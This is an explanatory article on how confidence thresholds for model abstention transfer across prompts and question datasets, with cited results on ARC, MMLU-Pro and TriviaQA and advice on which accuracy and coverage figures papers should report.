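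Changing the prompt can break the guarantee even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the threshold from the ordinary prompt, risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Tuning the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

A threshold tuned on a harder source domain can be too strict. Llama answered 28.8% of the ARC questions with a threshold tuned on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of questions with ten options each, and 69.5% with one tuned on ARC. The other two models answered none of the ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro threshold.

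Llama needed few graded ARC questions to do better. Tuning on 50 of them gave 27.7% coverage, 100 gave 55.9% and 500 gave 70.4%. Adding the MMLU-Pro questions to those 500 lowered it to 41.7%, so the source data reduced coverage once there were enough questions from the new domain.

Salem and colleagues also found zero coverage when moving from NQ-Open to TriviaQA, and concluded that thresholds can't transfer between such datasets. However, coverage was also zero with thresholds tuned on TriviaQA alone, so probably no threshold could guarantee 10% risk on TriviaQA, whichever dataset it was tuned on.

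### What to report

A paper on abstention in new domains should report the actual accuracy and coverage at the transferred threshold, along with the coverage at the best threshold in hindsight. The next table shows these figures for Methods A and B, with the threshold tuned for 80% accuracy at a base accuracy of 60%.

| New base accuracy | Method | Realised accuracy | Realised coverage | Hindsight coverage at 80% accuracy |
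|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | 64.0% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
| 40% | B | 64.0% | 51.7% | 0% |
| 80% | A | 91.4% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 80% | B | 91.4% | 72.4% | 100% |

In the harder domain, both methods miss the target by 16 points, and Method B looks better because it answers more questions at the same accuracy. The last column shows that Method A could meet the target with a stricter threshold, but Method B could not meet it at any threshold. In the easier domain, both methods beat the target and would look successful on realised accuracy alone, but they withhold answers unnecessarily because the model would meet the target by answering everything.

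*Knowing When to Answer* (2026), which covers questions about videos and their sound, reports the realised risk at a threshold chosen on validation data and the difference in coverage between that threshold and the best one in hindsight.

Readers also need to know how many answers the realised accuracy is based on, because an accuracy of 64% on 50 answers has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 76%. They need the base accuracy on both the tuning questions and the new ones so that they can use the odds formula to work out how much of a missed target comes from lower base accuracy and how much from a change in the confidence scores.
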